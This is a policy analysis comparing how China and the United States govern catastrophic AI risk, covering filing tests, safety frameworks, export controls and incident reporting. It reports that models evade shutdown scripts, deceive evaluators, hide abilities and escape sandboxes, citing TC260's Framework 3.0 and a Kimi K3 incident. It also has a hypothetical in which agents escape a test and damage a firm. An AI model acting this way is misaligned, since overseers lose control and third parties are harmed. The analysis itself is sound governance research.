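| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** | **100%** |

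Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and read the chatbot's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a chatbot can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Assessors repeat the test using software.

Two smaller question banks test refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse (285 in a sample of 300) and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer (15 in 300). The second bank must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

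So about three quarters of the required questions concern political and social content or discrimination. None of the 31 types explicitly covers chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Some questions about weapons would fit under promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering someone's health, but a company could fill its question bank without including any.

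The pass rate would also hide a serious weakness. Suppose all 50 of the company's terrorism questions, in a bank of 2,000, are about making bombs and pathogens. About 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. If the model gave full instructions every time, those answers would make up only a quarter of the 100 failures allowed. In the refusal test, the minimum of 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500 would put about 12 in a sample of 300, fewer than the 15 failures allowed. An official who noticed such answers would surely object, but the scores alone would not stop the filing.

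The assessment is also limited because the assessors judge single answers. They do not measure what a model can do over many steps with tools, as the American testing centre does when it lets a model act on a simulated network. A chatbot could therefore pass every test in the standard and still be very good at hacking.

Some parts of the standard help with security by requiring companies to check models regularly for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and reassess a model after an important update. These duties protect the model and its users from attackers but do little to protect outsiders from harm the model could cause.

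### What regulators enforce

The CAC mostly enforces rules on content. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, it dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, such as apps that undress people in photographs or clone voices without consent. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, but *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC punished the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-made content. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have punished a developer because a model was too good at hacking or could help someone make a weapon.

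How strictly officials apply the standard is also uncertain. The introduction to the English translation calls it "unclear how enforceable" the more stringent measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese developers. Reviewers also have many models to handle. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models.

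Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no duties on developers. The amendments also raised the top fine for the gravest breaches of ordinary cybersecurity duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which could matter if a developer's poor security led to a disaster.

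### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official treatment of severe risk. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024.

The first version already considered loss of control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the committee could not rule out future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, competing with humans for control.

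Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, added that loss of control might follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. It introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and a set of principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

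Officials released version 3.0 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats as present facts several things that its predecessors had treated as possibilities:

- Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions.
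- Some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and some have disguised their behaviour once they noticed that they were being tested.
- Models trying to raise their test scores have broken out of isolation and into real outside systems. The committee names no company, but the description matches the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- AI shows signs of improving itself recursively, at a pace that may outrun human prediction and control.

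The committee calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. It also wants research towards agreed international norms on catastrophic risk. It criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because users can remove the safeguards.

The framework is nonbinding advice from a standards committee. It sets no penalties and does not require developers to report to any official. But the same committee writes the technical standards that regulators use in filing, so concerns in the framework could enter the binding tests through a revised standard, without a new law.

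### Voluntary frameworks and new institutions

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the Chinese document that most resembles a Western developer's safety framework. It proposes two thresholds for each severe risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and special approval before deployment. A model that crosses the red line poses an intolerable risk, and its developer should suspend deployment or development.

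The laboratory then tested a set of Chinese and American models for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, autonomous AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It found that no model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results date from mid-2025, and models' hacking ability has since improved so much that the cyberattack finding is probably obsolete. The work still shows that Chinese researchers can run the kind of test that the filing procedure lacks. No regulator requires developers to adopt the thresholds or take the tests.

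Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined Western developers in pledging to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on red-team testing, transparency and frontier safety research. An industry alliance run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, organised the signing. These promises are enforceable only through reputation, and China has no law like SB 53 that requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

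The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It can represent Chinese experts abroad and coordinate their research, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

Also in February 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security among the dangers officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan directs officials and places no requirements on developers, but it would still matter in a crisis because the state can mobilise companies quickly once it has declared an emergency.

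### Rules for agents

In 2026 regulators turned to agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Reuters reports that in May the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines telling developers to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and reserve final decisions for the user. They are the closest Chinese regulators have come to turning the framework's language on control into instructions for companies, though guidelines are weaker than regulations.

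The industry ministry has gone further for consumer devices. Its Notice 42 of 2026 covers phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent, according to *从智能体终端管控新规看* (2026), an article promoting a security company's products. The notice deals with risk assessment, testing before a device may connect to the network, and declarations of what an agent can call on. The article stresses that the notice does not directly restrain models that a company runs on its internal network, where agents could do the most damage.

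*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July. The stated concerns were data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A benchmark limited to these would not cover weapons or hacking.

### The response to models that can hack

Chinese officials have treated the new cyber models mainly as a foreign threat. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. China also has models with some of the same abilities, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a sandbox at the British testing institute in August. There is no public sign that Chinese regulators tried to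 delay Moonshot's plan to publish its weights.

The strongest legal response came on 16 October, and it uses export control. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the commerce ministry's explanation for Xinhua, the state news agency:

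- The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.
- They would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, so that a company would need a licence.
- The spokesperson's stated reason was that non-state or malicious actors could use technology of this kind against infrastructure, defence and government systems.

The draft also restricts exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Like the American compute thresholds, this size threshold is an imperfect measure of a model's danger.

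The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They must tell the government who will receive the technology and for what purpose, but they do not need its approval.

The exceptions matter most for catastrophic risk because a foreign criminal could still use a powerful Chinese model online or download a newly published one. Technology that is already open-source falls outside the list. Publishing further AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as release more or less on notification. Selling access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as an export. The ministry has not explained whether the ban on malware technology would cover a general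 model that is also excellent at writing malware.

The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, which has helped Chinese models spread abroad. The controls would mainly stop foreign companies from buying or licensing China's best unpublished techniques. They would therefore protect China's AI industry as much as the public, though the spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control.

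### Which instruments bind

| Instrument | Force | Treatment of severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding on public services | Bans content such as incitement to terrorism, with no tests of dangerous abilities |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally voluntary, in practice needed for filing | None of its 31 risk types names weapons, cyberattack or loss of control |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding, but its AI article addresses the state | Calls for risk monitoring and supervision |
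| National emergency plan (2025) | Directs officials | Lists AI security among emergencies |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Official guidance | Loss of control in operation |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding now, while the bans and licences remain a draft | AI for malware and for finding vulnerabilities |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | The fullest official treatment |
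| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework (2025) | Voluntary | Thresholds and tests for each risk |
| Company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Red-team testing and frontier research |

China's binding rules largely don't cover models released only as weights or models used only inside the company that built them. A developer that only publishes weights is not obviously providing a service, so whoever uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China has to file instead. In practice, the large developers also run their own apps and file for those. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff has nothing to file, and no known rule requires it to tell the state what the model can do. Officials may learn a great deal informally, since the Party has members and often committees inside large companies, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

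China's cybersecurity rules would cover some incidents like the American ones. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. If an escaped model crippled a Chinese company's systems, that company would have to report the attack, but the rule does not cover an escape that causes no serious harm.

### The missing AI law

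A general AI law could close these gaps, but China does not have one. In August, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that research on such a law was accelerating. In November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation. Two days after that report, the standing committee of China's legislature adopted a batch of laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) shows that AI legislation was not among them. The committee did ratify the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads.

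The CAC can tighten rules quickly without a statute, because it does not need a vote to issue new measures and could ask TC260 to add weapons and cyberattacks to the filing tests. China's delay in passing a law therefore does less to explain its weak rules on severe risk than the similar delay in Congress does to explain America's.

### What Beijing wants

Observers disagree about whether Chinese leaders now take catastrophic risk seriously or are mainly interested in controlling information and building an industry.

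The case that China takes AI risk seriously rests on recent statements by senior leaders and institutions. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. Days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

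Party journals do not print such warnings casually, and lower-level officials use them to judge what they can safely propose. The successive versions of the framework also suggest that the concern is sincere, because the committee kept adding concrete evidence on loss of control when nothing forced it to. The Party also has a domestic political reason to fear AI that ignores orders, since it does not tolerate independent centres of power.

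Sceptics note that the state requires companies to pass tests on subversion and discrimination, but not on pathogens. TC260's framework ranks promoting AI innovation as the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. Money and official attention go to adoption. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) describes plans to spread AI through mining, manufacturing, energy and medicine, and a group of 34 model factories that have built more than 1,000 industrial agents. It also reports that China is leading work on an international standard for the risks of generative AI, and gives deepfakes and poisoned models as examples. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents safety largely as a condition for lasting industrial growth.

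Chinese reactions to American warnings fit this reading. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries most about people using AI to tear society apart, and that it dismissed the September alarm in Silicon Valley as "fearmongering". The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Developers are meanwhile pursuing what the journal described. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and no Chinese rule prevents this.

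The two readings rely on different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. The speeches and frameworks are good evidence that concern about loss of control has reached the top of the Party and is growing. The filing tests and penalties are better evidence of what the state will currently slow an industry down to control, which is still political and social content. Chinese rules often follow official language by a year or two, so the gap may only be a delay. A revised filing standard with tests for weapons and hacking would be the clearest sign that Beijing is closing the gap, since the committee that wrote version 3.0 could draft one without waiting for the legislature.

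## Whether US governance of catastrophic risk still exceeds China's

Chinese regulators can block a public chatbot before its launch, and no American authority has a clear legal power to do the same. But American testers know far more about whether a new model could break into a power company's network. The comparison therefore depends on what each state can require of a developer, what it can learn and what it can stop. Companies' scores on safety indexes don't measure this, because a company may behave well even where the government requires nothing of it.

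The table rates eight functions at three dates and counts a rule only where it bears on catastrophic risk. "US" includes the states. "Late 2025" means December 2025, when California had enacted SB 53 but the law did not yet bind anyone.

| Function | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before release | US: a mandatory federal survey, and tests of two unreleased models. China's filing tests covered content | US, narrowly: the reporting duty had gone, but testing by consent continued | US: early access by consent, and confidential risk summaries to California. China's filing tests still cover content |
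| Power to stop a release | China: officials could refuse to list a public chatbot. The US had no such power | China: no change in either country | China, narrowly: a settled power over public services. The US stopped one model with a legally doubtful letter |
| Published safety frameworks | Neither: voluntary in both | Neither: SB 53 not yet in force | US: binding in California, voluntary in China |
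| Incident reporting | Neither: no duty aimed at dangerous models | China, narrowly: network operators had to report serious cyber incidents from November | Level: California's duty covers some deception by models, and China's covers serious break-ins |
| Independent testing | US: federal testers had access to unreleased models | US: the same access, by consent. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai ran its own tests | US, less clearly: agreements with five developers, but the testing centre no longer publishes and has no permanent head |
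| Penalties actually imposed | Neither | Neither: Chinese penalties concerned content | Neither: American authorities have opened investigations only |
| Coverage of weapons, cyber and loss of control | US: binding reports on all three | Level: only advisory documents in force in both | US: SB 53 covers all three, though federal review covers only cyber. China's fullest text is advisory |
| Checks on abuse by the state | US: published rules, courts, Congress | US: no large change | US, by less: secret federal rules and a ban without a hearing, but courts, states and elections still constrain officials |

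By this measure, the United States was ahead at all three dates, mainly because its officials learned more. China had more power to stop a release throughout, which matters most once someone has found a danger. However, there is no public sign that its regulators have used that power because of hacking or weapons risks.

### How real the American lead was in 2024

The US lead lay almost entirely in what the government could find out. Biden's order had produced one mandatory survey of frontier developers, and AISI had tested two models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a less familiar source of information, classified testing. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment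 to see whether they could help someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons. NNSA and Anthropic also built classifiers to detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. Nothing public suggests that a Chinese agency was doing similar work.

Some observers at the time thought the United States was already behind. A Taipei Times (2024) column that September advised American regulators to follow China by writing narrow laws on known risks. The columnist wrote that federal regulation was absent, overlooking the mandatory survey, though the government had published almost nothing about its results. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) similarly describes the American approach as market-driven, with existing agencies applying existing law. Both judgements are fair for AI regulation as a whole but less fair for catastrophic risk, on which Biden's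 order imposed duties that China's rules did not.

American companies had also promised more than Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to join the 2024 international safety commitments, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all signed. But no American authority could have enforced those promises, so they don't count in a comparison of the two governments.

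The 2024 lead also depended on a single executive order. Trump cancelled the reporting duty within weeks of the first date in the table, and by the end of 2025 China had narrowed the gap with a new incident-reporting rule and a second version of its safety framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described one passage of that framework as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models absorb knowledge of weapons. TC260 advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, but the filing standard that took effect two months later did not cover these weapons.

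California accounts for most of the American recovery in 2026, and for now the binding part of the US lead depends on that state alone. Without the states, the row on frameworks would read "neither", the row on incident reporting would favour China, and the United States would cover only one dangerous ability, cyberattack, and only through a voluntary scheme. The United States would still learn more, test better and restrain its officials more than China, but its lead would be about as thin as in late 2025.

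### One model in San Francisco and Hangzhou

Suppose two companies, one in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou, each have annual revenue of $2 billion and each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations under the rules of December 2026. Both models are very good at finding unknown software flaws and turning them into attacks.

The training run takes about 99 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips performing 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second. Neither company has to tell any official that it has started. The San Francisco company must already have published a safety framework, and it must keep the framework's commitments on protecting the model's weights. Its safety staff have legal protection if they report a serious danger to the state Attorney General. The Hangzhou company must vet its training data if it plans to launch a public chatbot, but the vetting concerns illegal content. A rule that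 the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have required the San Francisco company to notify the Commerce Department up to six months before the run.

Both companies then have their own staff use the model for four months to write code and run experiments. The San Francisco company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every quarter, so the office receives at least one. The company has no federal obligations at this stage, although it may invite the testing centre to evaluate the model. The Hangzhou company has nothing to file, because China's 2023 measures exempt models that the public cannot use. About seven months after training began, California may have a page or two on the model's hacking ability, while Chinese officials know only what they have learned informally.

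The San Francisco company can give federal agencies up to 30 days with the model before trusted partners receive it. The law does not require this, but the company knows what happened to Anthropic. On the day of release, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Officials who are alarmed can ask for a delay. If the company refuses, the Commerce Department may try another export control letter.

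In Hangzhou, the required steps depend on how a model is released. A public chatbot has to go through filing, and Beijing can refuse it. The model could pass every required test without anyone measuring its hacking ability. That matters because a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter by Concordia AI.

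A company that publishes only the weights has no service to file. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, became public within a week of the Chinese government's proposal to ban exports of technology that generates malicious code (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television telling AI companies they could continue commercialisation "as usual".

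Two months later, agents running the model escape one of the developer's tests, break into a freight firm and delete records worth $3 million. Nobody is hurt. In San Francisco, the developer must report this to California only if the model also deceived it in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. In Hangzhou, the freight firm must tell the authorities, usually within four hours, if the damage counts as serious, but the developer has no clear duty to report.

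If the attack also disabled the brakes on one of the freight firm's lorries and the driver died, the San Francisco developer would have to report a loss of control to the state within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger. The freight firm in Hangzhou would still have four hours to report. Chinese officials would probably hear of a serious attack first, but California would get a fuller account from the company that caused it.

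Californians could also read the framework and the transparency report, while people in Hangzhou could find the chatbot on the regulator's list of approved services, which does not show how dangerous it is.

### Analysts who put the United States ahead

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most direct argument for an American lead. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted an approach in which every frontier company publishes a plan for dangerous abilities, tests new models for them, and takes the planned precautions if the tests find any. The post argues that China only has to copy this approach, because its regulators already impose much heavier rules on content and so have the legal authority and staff to enforce it.

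*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) shows how the copying might work. It proposes that Chinese developers test their models at set intervals so that officials could track catastrophic risk. It defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which fits both SB 53 and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Differing definitions of catastrophe would therefore be a small obstacle to copying.

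The argument gives American law too much credit when it moves from publishing a plan to testing and taking precautions, because SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests and precautions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If China copied California's law exactly, Chinese developers would decide how strong their own frameworks were. This would still improve on China's current rules, under which a developer can abandon its safety promises without breaking any law.

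Sceptics also object that an American lead that depends on presidential discretion cannot last. The federal government had a mandatory survey in 2024, no reporting duty in 2025, and a secret voluntary scheme backed by an improvised ban in 2026, while China's 2023 measures stayed in force throughout. The sceptics are right about the federal government. A developer planning two years ahead can rely more on the Chinese filing procedure than on any White House arrangement.

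But reviewers in Beijing have at least as much discretion and can withhold approval for reasons that no outsider sees. American officials meet resistance when they use theirs. A customer sued over the June letter, a non-profit went to court to obtain the unpublished framework, and two states finished or passed frontier laws after Trump ordered his officials to challenge such laws. SB 53 is also a statute, so only California's lawmakers, a court or Congress can remove it. Congress is the main danger, because a federal law that capped state requirements and imposed only weak duties would erase most of what put the United States ahead in 2026.

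### Analysts who put China ahead

*US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes a "China-shaped hole" in the American debate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for evaluators inside AI companies, then regulation, then coordination among democracies and finally agreements with China. Carr replies that it is odd to treat China as the difficult last participant, because it already has an extensive system of assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature on the July conference in Shanghai, portrays China as filling a gap left by Trump's policy.

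*As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026), a Caixin Global commentary, says that China mandates filing and safety assessments, while the US federal government requires neither and relies on cooperation with developers. It acknowledges that California and New York have passed binding laws, and describes the result as a dual system in which Washington promotes innovation and the states regulate risk.

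The best evidence for this side is in Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI in China and finds them far more demanding than either version of Trump's June order. Some companies waited several months for approval under the 2023 measures, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. Regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 have since spent years writing tests with companies and reviewing the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes China's later rules on labelling, human-like chatbots and agents.

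How much the rules demand does not show which dangers they cover. Amodei wants evaluators to look for dangerous abilities, whereas the tests China requires look mainly for unacceptable answers. Caixin Global's commentary also confuses strictness with coverage when it calls Chinese tools effective against malicious use. The tools do work against fake voices and undressing apps, but the filing tests do not single out cyberattacks or weapons. Sheehan avoids this mistake, writing that the 2023 regulation's main purpose was to keep models within China's controls on information. He uses the Chinese case to show that regulation and competition can coexist.

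Critics who say that Chinese rules target speech are therefore right about present law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues more generally that a system's risk category in China depends mainly on its capacity to shape political discourse. The criticism is much less convincing as a forecast. Sheehan explains that each Chinese regulation reuses the tools of earlier ones, and regulators could put questions about pathogens and hacking into the existing tests.

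Some of that preparation has begun. In February 2026 the state think tank CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, adding tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China #26* describes it as the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul so far. In November officials announced standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. Standards for the development stage would begin to close the gap in China's coverage of unreleased models.

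Other signs suggest that Beijing is in no hurry. The think tank that tested the coding models gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law places no duties on developers and, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, sits in a chapter on support and promotion. China has most of the administrative machinery it would need to govern these risks, but its leaders have not yet chosen to use it.

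### Analysts who see convergence on state control

Before Trump signed his June order, Loesel (2026) warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that the United States might copy China by accident. Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He recounts that Beijing began registering algorithms in 2022 as a light requirement that applied after deployment. Regulators later turned registration into a licence by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity with "core socialist values". He argues that a White House that could keep developers from earning revenue would gain the same leverage. It might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later president could ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

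Part of this soon proved true. Within two months of his article, the US government had forced one company's models off the market and influenced who could use another's. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described governments that increasingly want a say in when frontier systems come out and who may use them. By autumn the Chinese government had proposed its own export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off open models, though it was not doing so.

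Loesel's prediction is less secure where he uses Chinese history to predict American politics. Chinese regulators were able to turn a registry into a licence because no court or opposition party could stop them. An American president who demanded political changes to a model would face First Amendment lawsuits and, from January, a Congress run by the other party. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thinks the United States should not copy China, because much of the Chinese approach conflicts with American values on free speech and state power over companies, but it adds that Americans can still learn from China's regulatory and technical infrastructure.

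Loesel's preferred alternative has become less convincing for a different reason. He wanted developers to keep sharing models voluntarily with the testing centre, which he saw as free of political leverage. Officials have since told the centre to stop publishing, and the White House has sought closer control of it. Voluntary testing can also be used politically if the public cannot see the results.

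The differences between the two gates do not all favour the United States. China publishes the number of test questions and the 90% pass mark in a standard, but American developers cannot look up the cyber threshold or the rules of their review. However, American officials are screening for a real danger, and nobody has shown that they have judged a model's political answers under the federal framework.

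The Asia Society sees a different similarity between the two systems, an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack power over releases, and the officials with that power mostly lack the skill to test. The American testing centre has the expertise but no power over releases, and China's Cyberspace Administration is in the opposite position. China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

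This is the most useful of the three comparisons because it shows what each country would have to add. China needs a revised standard, which could come quickly, and testers with access to unreleased models. The United States already has testers but would need Congress to create a lawful power to refuse. It is uncertain whether China's testers could catch up quickly. The Asia Society found no sign that they had the close working relationships inside companies that the American centre has built since 2024.

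The US and China share some fears about AI but have so far produced little common regulation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. A Caixin Global commentary lists cyberattacks and misuse by non-state groups among the shared worries. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI, but the Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced this as a formal outcome of their summit while Washington had issued no parallel statement. An earlier round of talks, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the change of US president.

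### What the capability gap changes

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. The testing centre's estimates range from four months for hacking to eight months overall. China Daily, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave less than one year in some cases. Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, cited a gap of 12 to 24 months in a paper described in Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. The testing centre's figures deserve more weight because it published its method and has no product to sell, though the officials above it have political interests.

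Equally strict rules would not give equal protection, because new dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in American models, when nobody has experience of containing them. Chinese officials can watch what happens and prepare, as the minister of state security did when he wrote about Mythos. The United States therefore needs stronger rules than China just to face the same remaining risk, and a lead in the table does not show that the difference is large enough.

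The protection from American rules is also temporary, because Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. A downloadable Chinese model could match its hacking ability in August if the lag is four months, in December if it is eight months, or in April 2028 if it is two years. After that, filters on American models and lists of vetted partners no longer keep the ability from criminals. Early access is valuable mainly because defenders can fix flaws before then.

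For the rest of the world, the most important gap in Chinese law is therefore its omission of open weights. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models that anyone can download. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. American law has the same gap, since the federal access framework also leaves out open weights, but the strongest open models are now Chinese.

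The gap also affects the argument that regulation would let China win the AI race. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Sheehan counters that Chinese companies largely caught up under the heaviest AI rules in the world. He attributes this to talent, capital and engineering, and he credits computing power and capital for the advantage that American companies have since regained. His evidence shows that a country can regulate heavily and still compete, though Chinese companies spent months waiting for approval in 2023.

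If the American lead is eight months, the current 30-day US review takes up one-eighth of it, and the 90-day review in the abandoned draft would have taken up three-eighths. Measured against the four-month lag in hacking, the shares are a quarter and three-quarters. These figures are upper limits, because a developer can keep training its next model during the review. The review does delay sales, which gives rivals a little longer to win customers.
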